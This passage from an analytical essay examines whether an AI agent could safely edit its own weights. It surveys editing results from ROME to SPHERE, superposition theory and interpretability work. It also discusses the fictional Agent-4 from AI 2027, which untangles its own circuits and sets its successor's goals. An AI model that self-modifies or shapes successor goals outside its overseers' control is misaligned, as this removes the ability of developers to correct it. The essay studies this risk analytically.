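where Δᵢⱼ is the change to one weight, Fᵢⱼ is its sensitivity and λ sets the overall strength. If one weight is 100 times as sensitive as another, moving it by the same amount costs 100 times as much, so the edit shifts towards the less sensitive weight. For small changes, half the sum (without λ) approximates how far the model's predictions move.

Sensitivity was very uneven across the weights. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, 1 per cent of the weights accounted for 53 per cent of the total sensitivity, though the figure for Llama-3-8B was 17 per cent. Over a run of CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, and scores on six general tests stayed steady. The map of sensitive weights also remained usable, since nearly three quarters of the most sensitive tenth were still in that group after 1,000 edits.

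The improvement in protecting neighbouring facts is less certain. In the main comparison, FisherEdit scored 75.7 per cent and AlphaEdit 73.3. When Yang, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the edits in three shuffled orders, FisherEdit averaged 73.9 and AlphaEdit 73.8. A better estimate of which weights matter helped with general abilities but did almost nothing for neighbouring facts.

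ManiEdit addresses a harder task, in which each edit teaches the model a whole passage. It penalises changes along directions that the model uses heavily when processing ordinary text, and it keeps new edits away from the keys of earlier ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues made 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, one at a time, and tested the model after every hundred. With two rival methods, AnyEdit and RECT, scores on tests of sentiment, grammar and paraphrase fell to almost zero within the first hundred edits. With MOSE, they had declined badly by 200 edits and were near zero by 500. ManiEdit kept all three scores within about one percentage point of the original model's.

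Two other tests showed more damage. The score on the MMLU exam fell from 70.4 to 64.9 per cent, and the score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 82.8 to 77.4. RECT did much worse, with an MMLU score of 9.3 after 100 edits, but this is still a noticeable loss of general knowledge after only 500 passages. Liu, Zhang and colleagues extended one run to 1,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, but in that run they measured only how well the model recalled the passages.

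AnyEdit applies AlphaEdit's kind of update to successive pieces of a text. AlphaEdit remained stable for about 3,000 short facts, but AnyEdit collapsed within 100 passages, so the amount of new material in each edit evidently matters as much as the number of edits. Researchers introducing a new method also have most reason to tune their own, so rival methods may do worse in their paper than they could. Liu, Zhang and colleagues mostly used the rivals' default settings.

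The longest successful run of edits is in Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*. Their method, SPHERE, weakens the parts of each change that act along the strongest directions of the edited layer's weights. They added it to AlphaEdit and made 15,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The model kept its original scores on arithmetic, logical inference and two kinds of question answering, while the scores of models edited with the older methods approached zero.

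Even so, the edits damaged the model. After 15,000 CounterFact edits, it gave the new answer as its first choice only 53 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on neighbouring facts had fallen from 18 per cent to 5. These figures are lower than those for AlphaEdit above because this test requires the model to give the exact answer, not just prefer it to one alternative. Liu, Gu and colleagues stopped at 5,000 edits on Qwen2.5-7B because further edits caused severe collapse with every method.

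Other researchers have made the change itself smaller or kept it apart from the original weights. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stop models from repeating passages of their training text. Earlier methods switched off the neurons responsible, which also removed whatever else those neurons did. The new method instead alters what each neuron adds to the model's internal signal, targeting one word at a time. It made about 75 times fewer updates than the closest earlier method and left 24 per cent of the passages recoverable, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier method. The gain in precision came from a better choice of where to intervene, as we would expect if crude tools cause the damage. The balance between suppressing a passage and sparing other text still varied from model to model.

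Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, argue that edits to existing weights have limited capacity and that interference between them accumulates. They leave the original weights alone and add one neuron, whose weights a second network generates for each question. If a third network classifies the question as unrelated to any edited fact, the method sets the added neuron's weights to zero and the original model answers. The method's lead over its rivals was larger at 10,000 edits than at 1,024. This gives a self-modifier another option, at least for changes that apply only to questions it can recognise. But because the method mostly avoids editing shared weights, its success does not show that careful editing of them is possible.

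### Fine-tuning that forgets less

The choice of tool matters in fine-tuning as well. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else supplied. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on language models and on a model that controls a robot. Among models that had learned a new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less of what they could do before.

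Their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model's existing behaviour. Suppose a model answers correctly in one style 30 per cent of the time, correctly in another style 1 per cent of the time, and wrongly the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning will mostly strengthen the first style, because the model produces it more often, whereas supervised examples might all be in the second. KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, is −ln 0.30, or 1.2, if the model moves entirely to the first style, and −ln 0.01, or 4.6, if it moves entirely to the second.

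Across their experiments, this distance on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, however it was trained. In a small image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal could calculate which correct answers required the least change. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So some of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning comes from poorly chosen examples, and choosing better ones removes it without changing the network's design. But if forgetting grows with distance, an agent that wants to behave very differently from its present self should expect to forget more.

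### Model size and length of pretraining

Better tools would help less if larger or more thoroughly trained models were also more fragile. The AlphaEdit reproduction allows a rough comparison of three related Llama models after 2,000 edits each. The score on neighbouring facts fell by 25 percentage points in the model with one billion weights, by 21 in the one with three billion, and by just over 20 in the one with eight billion. This suggests that larger models hold up slightly better. But Qwen2.5-3B lost only four points on the same test, so the differences between model families are larger than those between sizes.

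Fine-tuning studies disagree about whether larger models forget more. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found that larger pretrained networks, mainly for recognising images, forgot less as they learned new tasks (*Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*). Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in language models with one to seven billion weights (*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*). They suggest that the larger models may have forgotten more because they started with more ability to lose. This could also explain why Llama-3-8B lost more than GPT-J in the AlphaEdit reproduction.

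Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of the open model OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests after fine-tuning than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The paper also found that adding the same amount of random noise to a model's weights did more harm after longer pretraining. Adding random noise involves no editing method, so crude editing tools cannot explain this result. However, the model was small for the amount of text it was trained on, and a larger model might become this fragile only after much more pretraining, or not at all.

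### How far the trend can be extended

The reason to expect the damage to disappear is that it has fallen quickly. On Llama-3-8B, with edits in batches of 100, general abilities held up for about 1,000 edits with MEMIT (2022), about 3,000 with AlphaEdit (2024) and at least 15,000 with SPHERE (2025). That is a fifteenfold gain in three years. Another such gain would bring the number to 225,000 by late 2028, and researchers much more capable than people might get there sooner. If better methods keep raising the limit, the simplest explanation is that the earlier methods were bad.

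However, some damage remained after every repair. We might think this 95 per cent likely if entanglement is inherent and 60 per cent likely if the tools are immature. With these numbers, which are again only illustrative, the finding would raise the probability that entanglement is inherent from 50 to about 61 per cent, well short of the 89 per cent that the ideal experiment could provide.

The tests behind the trend are also narrow. Most are multiple-choice exams or short questions, and a model can pass them while something else has gone wrong, as in Anand's experiment. SPHERE's 15,000 edits preserved arithmetic and reading but removed most of the correct answers about neighbouring facts. The number of edits a model is said to survive therefore depends heavily on which losses the researchers measured.

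True corrections, however, may well do less harm than these experiments usually suggest. CounterFact's false statements conflict with much of what the model has learned, and a self-modifier would have little reason to insert them. The ZsRE questions are closer to ordinary corrections. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits from ZsRE, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on unrelated questions was 33 per cent, compared with 32 per cent before. The same number of CounterFact edits cut its score on neighbouring facts by about 20 points. Part of the difference comes from the tests, since CounterFact's neighbouring facts are deliberately close to the edited ones.

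The most serious difficulty is that a self-modifier would want to improve its general reasoning. To change a fact, an editor can look up the key for the fact's subject and try to leave all other keys alone, but better reasoning should change the answers to questions on almost every subject. AlphaEdit, FisherEdit and ManiEdit all treat changes in the model's other outputs as harm and prevent them by holding the network close to its present behaviour. FisherEdit in particular protects the weights that matter most to general predictions, many of which an improvement in reasoning would probably have to change. Researchers could therefore spend years reducing the side effects of inserting facts without making improvements in reasoning any safer.

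Ordinary training is a closer comparison. Developers further train a network that merely continues text to make it a useful assistant, often improving its mathematics and programming while leaving most of its other abilities intact. They do not know what most of the weights do, but they choose the training material carefully, test the results and discard bad versions. This is good evidence that an entangled network can be broadly improved, but the process includes many failed attempts, and a self-modifier would need some way to make those failures harmless.

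## Whether entanglement is inherent to learned networks

Better editing methods have reduced side effects but not eliminated them. If the remaining damage comes from the networks themselves, the likely cause is entanglement, meaning that many abilities depend on the same weights. The term covers three things. Interference means that unrelated facts or abilities disturb each other because the network stores them in overlapping directions. Shared mechanism means that one circuit does the same job in many tasks, such as adding numbers in both shopping bills and physics problems. Logical dependence means that changing one belief ought to change others. A well-written computer program would also have shared mechanisms and logical dependence, so only interference is specific to how learned networks store information.

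### Beliefs that ought to change together

When Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also changed leagues and countries. Even a neatly designed database would need several corrections if it stored each of these facts separately. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, they tested whether edited models get them right. For example, after changing which woman a model names as someone's mother, they might ask it to name that person's siblings. They also asked questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

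With the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND, average scores ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. Leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, worked better. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in its prompt, but fewer when the fact was edited into its weights. When the ROME-edited LLaMA failed, it gave the old answer only about a fifth of the time. Otherwise it declined to answer or gave a different wrong or irrelevant answer.

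These failures are not evidence for premise 2, because any mind that changes a belief has to work out what follows from the change. A changed answer is also not always damage, partly because some answers logically depend on the changed belief and should change with it.

### How superposition makes room

Interference comes from superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network responds to, such as being written in French. Suppose a network represents each feature by adding a vector in a particular direction to a layer's output. If the directions are at right angles to each other, a later layer can detect one feature without picking up the others. But a layer that outputs three numbers has room for only three directions at right angles.

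*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a network with three neurons that has to represent six features. The network cannot keep all six at right angles, but it can spread them out along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Any two of these lines meet at about 63 degrees, and the cosine of that angle, 0.45, is the overlap between two features. When one feature is present at strength 1, a later layer that reads any of the other five receives a false signal of size 0.45.

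That is a lot of noise, but the room for extra directions grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. If we pick two directions at random in d dimensions, the chance that they overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so it is possible to choose them with no overlap above ε if N is no larger than

e^(dε²/4)

With 1,000 dimensions and a tolerated overlap of 0.2, this gives about 22,000 directions. Raising the tolerated overlap to 0.3 gives about 6 billion. Doubling the dimensions to 2,000 and keeping the overlap at 0.2 gives about 485 million.

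The false signals add up when many features are present at once, much as the disturbances from many edits do. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 features in random directions would together produce a false signal about as strong as a real feature. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at a time. Language meets this condition well because most of what a model has learned is irrelevant to any one sentence.

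Wider layers have less interference between any two features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that the squared overlap between tightly packed features is inversely proportional to the layer's width, so a layer 100 times as wide would have about a tenth of the overlap. Their simplified model also predicts that a network's error is inversely proportional to its width. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that real language models come close, with a measured exponent of 0.91 compared with the predicted 1, but adds that this match does not show that interference causes the errors throughout a network.

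### Why repeated edits interfere

ROME's formula gives the share of one edit that reaches a bystander fact. Hu and colleagues extended it to a series of edits. After n edits, the value of a bystander with key k has moved by

Σᵢ p(kᵢ, k) δᵢ

where kᵢ is the key of the i-th edited fact, δᵢ is the change that the edit makes to that fact's own value, and p is the share of the change that reaches the bystander. For every p to be zero, all the keys would have to be at right angles once the formula has rescaled them, and a layer has too few dimensions for that. Edited facts suffer as well, and the earliest ones suffer most because every later edit disturbs them.

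Hu and colleagues expect this interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits. But they also found that the overlaps average about zero, so the movements should partly cancel, as they do with random keys. If each edit typically moves a bystander by 0.03 times the edit's size, 10,000 edits move it by 300 times the size of one edit when the movements all add up, but by only about three times when their directions are random.

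Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps between 128 facts in 11 models with up to 13 billion weights. They found some overlap in every layer of every model, though most overlaps were close to zero and a few were very large. Within each family of models, the overlaps were more tightly bunched around zero in the larger models, and they conclude that superposition weakens as models grow. This would help anyone editing a very large model. However, their measure, kurtosis, describes how peaked a distribution is and how heavy its tails are, so it does not directly give the size of a typical overlap. A larger model also stores more facts that an edit could disturb.

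The largest overlaps were between particular facts. In GPT-J's first layer, the keys for "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" were practically identical. An edit there that makes French the native language of Mayakovsky, a Russian poet, does the same for Bukovsky, a Soviet dissident. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" were also inseparable. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same characters, and at the first layer the model has done little to combine the end of a name with what comes before it. If so, editing a later layer could separate these facts, although later layers have overlaps of their own.

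Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason" that repeated editing fails. Their derivation supports this for editors that use ROME's formula, but it does not show that every way of changing a network's weights would cause the same interference.

### Whether networks have to pack their features

A network could avoid interference by giving each feature its own neuron, but it would then need far more neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied simple logical features, such as whether two particular inputs are both present. They proved that computing m of these features at once takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, and they designed a network that comes close to this limit. For a million features, the limit is about 4,500 neurons, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, compared with a million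 if each feature had its own neuron.

The best argument that entanglement is inherent is that overlapping features make a network more efficient. Developers want as much ability as possible from a given amount of computation, and a network with overlapping features can do the work of one more than 200 times as wide. The most capable networks will therefore overlap their features. A superintelligence developed from one would do the same, and it would probably use any spare capacity to learn something else. A better editing tool would not help, because the overlap is in the network itself.

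Adler and Shavit also show a limit on how tightly a network can pack its features. A layer can store exponentially many features, but with n neurons it can compute only on the order of n²/log n of them. Computing m features also takes at least on the order of m log m weights, so the number of features a network can compute is roughly proportional to its number of weights. Features that share neurons may still be computed largely separately. In one part of Adler and Shavit's design, for example, each output has its own channel, although the channels share neurons.

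The lower limit on the number of weights applies to any program controlled by adjustable numbers, so rewriting a network as legible code would not necessarily make it small. But the proofs concern simple logical functions with only a few inputs active at once. Nobody knows how closely a language model's features resemble these functions.

### One circuit for many tasks

Sharing circuits can also be useful. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the same sum with different objects. It added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong in all three. They conclude that GPT-3 used different circuits for the same sum. Six attempts on one old model are weak evidence for this, but the example illustrates a disadvantage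 of not sharing. An agent with separate circuits for adding pencils and adding chickens would have to improve each one separately.

If one circuit handles several tasks, an improvement to it helps all of them, but a mistake harms them all too. Programmers accept the same risk when they write a function once and use it in fifty places. They usually prefer this to fifty copies because they can look up where the program uses the function and test it thoroughly. Improving general reasoning is worthwhile for a self-modifier because many tasks share the same mechanism, so removing the sharing would remove the benefit.

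Nobody has a list of the places where a neural network uses a given circuit. As *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. An engineer who has worked out what a weight does in one task may therefore be wrong about its role in another.

### How much depends on training

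Kumar and colleagues argue that conventional training tends to produce what they call a fractured entangled representation. The network may handle one idea with several disconnected circuits instead of a shared one, while its circuits for unrelated ideas interfere with each other.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Each picture comes from a small neural network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull in the conventional way, and the two pictures look identical.

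They then varied the networks' weights one at a time. In the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, and most changes kept the picture symmetrical. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The two networks had the same layout and did the same task, so neither layout nor task can explain the difference. The bred network shared its weights no less, but it shared them between things that belong together, such as the two sides of the skull.

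These networks are tiny, and each draws a single picture. Breeding may also have favoured orderly networks, because visitors chose among variations and would have preferred those that still showed something recognisable. People cannot breed a language model by hand in this way.

However, breeding may not be necessary. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to encourage orderly representations during ordinary training. A second network learns to compress the first one's internal signals, and the first is penalised when its signals are hard to compress. This produced more symmetrical internal patterns in a network trained to draw a butterfly. It also helped a small network learn division in modulo-97 arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network typically reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the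 usual number of training steps. If orderly networks also learn faster, developers may have a reason besides editing to build them. But nobody knows whether the method works on large language models or would reduce the side effects of editing them.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to reduce entanglement more directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall error.

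One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. In one sparse model, one neuron detects that there is an opening mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later layer copies this information to the end of the text. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. An engineer who wanted to change the circuit could check the other 32 for possible side effects, but an ordinary model would have far too many connections to check.

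Sparse models are clearer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. An agent with enough hardware for 1,000 copies of itself could run only one to ten copies of a sparse equivalent. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. Some entanglement also remained in the more complex tasks, where concepts were still spread over several neurons that had other functions too. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful.

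Together these experiments count against the idea that every learned network must be as entangled as today's. Training affects how much unrelated things interfere, and a designer can reduce the interference by accepting a less capable model or using more computing power. That tradeoff matters less to an agent that has plenty of computing power and wants to change itself safely than to a company competing to sell the most capable model. But an agent that starts out as an ordinary network would first have to turn itself into a sparse one, which is a very large modification.

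### Taking existing weights apart

An agent might not need a different network if it could separate the mechanisms in the one it has. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits each table of weights into a sum of many terms of the form uvᵀ, the same form as a ROME edit. In each term, v determines what the term reads from the layer's input and u determines what it writes to the output (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026). The sum can have more terms than the table has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

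A table can be written as a sum in endless ways, most of which would be meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a sum in which as few terms as possible matter for any one input. They also require that removing the other terms, in any combination, leaves the model's output nearly unchanged. They applied this to a language model with 67 million weights and found about 10,000 active terms, many of which had a recognisable function.

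One of these terms responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiling face, but hardly responded to colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its u so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked, but it had more side effects than fine-tuning with LoRA on 947 examples. LoRA trained on ten examples did less damage than the hand edit in the text around emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues had also picked an easy case, because the model seemed to have a few terms devoted entirely to emoticons.

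This experiment comes closer than the ROME experiments to the ideal test of premise 2, but its account of the network was still far from complete. In one example, even predicting a single closing bracket involved 162 terms. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran a search for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant terms to remove, the model's predictions changed moderately after 20 steps (a KL divergence of 0.83) and enormously after 320 (40.2). Terms that look irrelevant one at a time can therefore matter a great deal together. The side effects of the emoticon edit may come from such hidden connections or from a crude choice of u, the first one Bushnaq and colleagues tried.

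Later work has made the method require less computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that finds only the mechanisms used on a chosen set of data, so an agent could study one ability without analyzing its whole network. But to predict the side effects of changing those mechanisms, the agent would also need to know what they do on all the data it left out.

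### From shared weights to dangerous changes

If every efficient network packs its features and reuses its circuits, side effects are likely, but a change is not necessarily dangerous. An agent can avoid or allow for the side effects it can predict, and it loses little from those it can repair.

Side effects are already fairly predictable in today's models. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) predicts how far an edit to one fact will shift a model's answer about another, using the cosine between the internal signals that the two facts produce at a single middle layer before any editing. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between predicted and actual shifts was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that the cosine ranked all the pairs of facts in the right order. An older method that compares gradients, the directions in which training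 would push the weights, reached only 0.31 to 0.69.

Suppose that predicted and actual shifts each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8. An agent that checked the 10 per cent of facts with the highest predicted shifts would find about nine in ten of the worst-affected 1 per cent. That would help a great deal, but among a million facts the agent would still miss about 900 of the 10,000 worst. Baser and colleagues' figures may also overstate the method's accuracy, because they chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise a correlation.

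Someone who knows how a circuit works can predict failures that nobody has seen yet. Gao and colleagues found that one sparse model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Repair can also be easier than the geometry of a single layer suggests. Suppose a layer has three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Since the third key is the sum of the other two, no change to the layer's table can alter the third value without altering at least one of the others. But we can change the third value alone by adding a neuron that takes the two numbers in a key, x and y, and outputs x + y − 1.5, or zero if that is negative. This neuron outputs 0.5 for (1, 1) and zero for the other two keys.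 In a real network, it is hard to find a neuron that responds only to the right inputs among the enormous number of possible ones.

Shared mechanisms may even make some repairs easier. If emergent misalignment spreads through a shared mechanism, its correction could spread the same way, which would help explain why a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse it.

Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Packing features together causes some of the damage, and better tools will probably not remove all of that damage from an efficient network. But the amount of damage depends on how the network was trained, and an editor can predict and repair much of it. The worst case for a self-modifier is a change to a mechanism that nearly everything uses. A method like Baser and colleagues' would correctly predict that almost every answer will shift, but this would not help the agent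 find which answers will get worse.

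## Whether a superintelligence would understand its own weights

An agent needs to know something about how its network produces answers to predict which ones an edit will make worse. Today's engineers mostly lack that knowledge. One reply to the argument from side effects is therefore that the damage happens because the editors don't understand the network, whereas a superintelligence would. If that is right, the experiments with ROME and AlphaEdit provide little evidence about such an agent, and premise 4, that it could not find and undo the damage in time, is false.

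*If Anyone Builds It* makes this reply briefly, comparing today's AIs to people, who do not understand the neurons in their own skulls, and adding that "if AIs keep getting smarter, that will eventually change". An AI might learn to understand and edit its own weights, or work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. The supplement states confidently that AIs will eventually be able to change themselves freely, but it is tentative about how, and its list of possibilities includes "Perhaps something else". It does not estimate how capable an AI would have to be to understand its own weights.

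### What understanding would have to achieve

Researchers took apart a small network that had learned modular, or clock-style, addition and found that it turns each number into angles and adds by combining rotations. Reading the mechanism means knowing this. Predicting an edit's effects means knowing in advance which sums will come out wrong if a particular weight is doubled. Avoiding bad effects means finding a way to make the intended change without affecting the other sums. Designing an improvement means inventing a better way to add and connecting it to the rest of the network.

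Some of these four achievements are possible without the others. Ordinary training improves a network without anyone reading its mechanisms. Baser and colleagues used a single cosine to predict which facts an edit would disturb, without explaining how the model stores those facts. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, worked out how a circuit counts brackets and used what they learned to predict a new failure.

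Protein research has an especially clear example of a model that made predictions before anyone knew how it worked. The AI model ESMFold takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and predicts the shape the chain folds into. *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* presents the first analysis of how the core of that model works. The researchers recorded the model's internal signals for a protein that contains a hairpin, where the chain doubles back on itself, and copied them into the model while it processed a protein made of helices. In the model's early blocks, copying the signals for individual amino acids made a hairpin appear in the predicted shape, but in the late blocks, only the signals for pairs of amino acids had this effect. The model apparently processes the chemistry first and the geometry afterwards.

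### Agent-4's rewrite

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, describes an AI that achieves all four. Earlier AIs in the story know no more about their own circuits than people are born knowing about neuroscience. In the "race" ending, Agent-4, an AI that does research for a fictional company, works out in November 2027 how its circuits function and untangles them, turning many of its weights into "readable (albeit very long and arcane) code". The result, called Agent-5, is part neural network and part ordinary program, and it is faster and more rational than Agent-4. Agent-4 also has to decide what goals to give it.

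The forecast suggests how the research might go. Agent-4 starts by running huge numbers of small experiments on tiny networks and builds theories from the results about superposition and grokking, a network's sudden change from memorising examples to solving new ones. It then uses these theories to find understandable and more efficient algorithms for what small networks do, such as recognising images or predicting text as well as GPT-2. Next it tests which techniques work on larger networks and refines them until they scale efficiently. Finally, it applies them to itself and identifies its important circuits.

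People have begun the small experiments, but they are a long way from finding the algorithms. Bushnaq and colleagues took apart a language model about half the size of the smallest GPT-2, and their list of its terms is far from a readable program that predicts text.

*AI 2027* gives two reasons for expecting the rewrite to make Agent-4 more capable. The first is that training is a local search, so it can settle on a design that no small change improves, even if a very different design would be much better. Evolution has the same limitation, and the forecast gives the human eye as an example of a poor design that evolution never corrected. An agent that understood its own design could switch directly to a better one. It is uncertain how often this would help, because in a network with billions of weights some small change usually still helps, so training may get stuck less often than evolution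 did.

The other reason is that language models tend to learn many special-purpose tricks where one general method would do. For example, they are far worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator. They can call a calculator program, but each call takes time. An agent that understood its own circuits could build an exact calculator into them. According to the forecast, other mental operations should also have simpler and more general forms.

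Arithmetic is a favourable example, because people already know a short, exact method for it. Much of the information in a language model can't be reduced to a short method. No formula gives the cities that have cathedrals, or the words that suit a funeral. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that the older picture of self-improvement relied on separating code, which is fairly simple, from data, which is irreducibly complicated. In a neural network, the weights contain both. Agent-4 would have to separate them before it could improve the code, and most of what it separated out might be data. The forecast allows for this to some extent, since its Agent-5 is still partly a neural network.

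A rewrite is also a very large edit, which can do damage of its own. Suppose that an agent rewrote as code the 162 terms behind the prediction of a single closing bracket in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, that each rewritten term worked 99.9 per cent of the time, and that any mistake made the prediction wrong. If the mistakes were independent, the prediction would be right only 85 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁶²). The agent could catch many of these mistakes by running the old and new versions side by side. This works less well when the aim is to improve what a circuit does rather than preserve it, because some of the answers should then differ.

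### The protein-folding comparison

Agent-4 succeeds because it can tell what a change to its weights will do. In the LessWrong discussion, commenters briefly debated whether any AI could do this. One thought that AIs could become very good at predicting the results of weight edits, as they had with protein folding, and might then be able to create circuits for new kinds of reasoning directly. Someone replied that this was fanciful, arguing that nobody can know how training would change the weights without running the training computation or an equivalent, and that this computation needs feedback on the network's performance. Someone then answered that predicting a protein's shape without simulating its physics had seemed equally fanciful.

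Protein shapes may have been unusually easy for AI to learn to predict. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* summarises Yudkowsky's explanation of why AI could do this. Evolution has repeatedly found sequences that fold reliably, so the relation between sequence and shape must be fairly regular, and a learning system with enough data should be able to recover it. Neural networks have a similar regularity, since training by small steps works only if a small change to the weights has a roughly predictable effect on the error. But evolution discards proteins that fold unreliably because they tend to be useless, while ordinary training does not select against networks in which large edits have surprising effects.

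A weight edit also has more in common with a mutation than with folding. A biologist who knows a protein's shape may still not know how replacing one amino acid will affect its function. Models built to predict protein shapes also help predict the effects of mutations, although that problem remains difficult. Similarly, a model that could predict how an edit would change a network's internal signals might not be able to predict whether the network would still reason well.

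Weight edits are easier to study than proteins in one respect, because an AI can quickly produce its own training data. Determining a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months, but an AI can edit a copy of a network and test it within minutes, as often as its computing power allows. A rank-one edit also takes few numbers to describe. In the layers of Llama-3-8B that MEMIT and AlphaEdit change, u has 4,096 numbers and v has 14,336, so about 18,000 describe the whole edit to one table.

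The claim that prediction requires the training computation is partly right. Let w stand for all the weights, L(w) for the network's error on some set of examples, and Δ for a proposed change. For a small change,

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g, the gradient, lists how fast the error changes with each weight, and H records how each pair of weights interacts. The reply is right that calculating g requires running the network on the examples. But the same g then works for every small change, and each new Δ takes only one multiplication per weight and a sum. For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, too many to write out. The agent doesn't need the whole table, though. It can calculate HΔ for one proposed change with a few times the computation a gradient takes, or it can apply the change to a copy and measure the error.

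So even today's engineers can easily check one edit on a chosen set of questions. Predicting its effect on questions that nobody has chosen is harder, but the evidence there favours the optimistic side of the exchange. Baser and colleagues' cosine made better predictions than a comparison of gradients and required no training computation, though it predicts only how far an answer will move.

The point about feedback is strongest for facts, since an AI can't learn who won yesterday's election by studying its own weights. It is weaker for methods of reasoning. An agent that found an approximate addition circuit in its network would already know the right sums, because it could work them out slowly or with a calculator. It could then use its knowledge of arithmetic to design a better circuit. It is unknown how much of general reasoning is like addition in this way. The commenter who proposed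 editing weights by prediction also cited a maze-solving network that people had steered toward the top right corner by adding a vector. That vector changes the network's signals while it runs but not its weights, so the example is weaker evidence about editing than it appears.

### What models can report about their own internals

A language model doesn't automatically have access to its weights. It can state its name and size because its training text or instructions contained them. Experiments have tested whether models can also detect what happens inside them, or learn to describe it.

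Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice concepts planted in their internal signals. To find the direction for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's signals when it was asked about the word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that an experimenter might inject a thought, added the direction to its signals in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, so it could not have guessed from its own output.

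With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, so their false-alarm rate is probably below about 3 per cent. Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The models did not start answering yes, so the injections had not just made them more agreeable.

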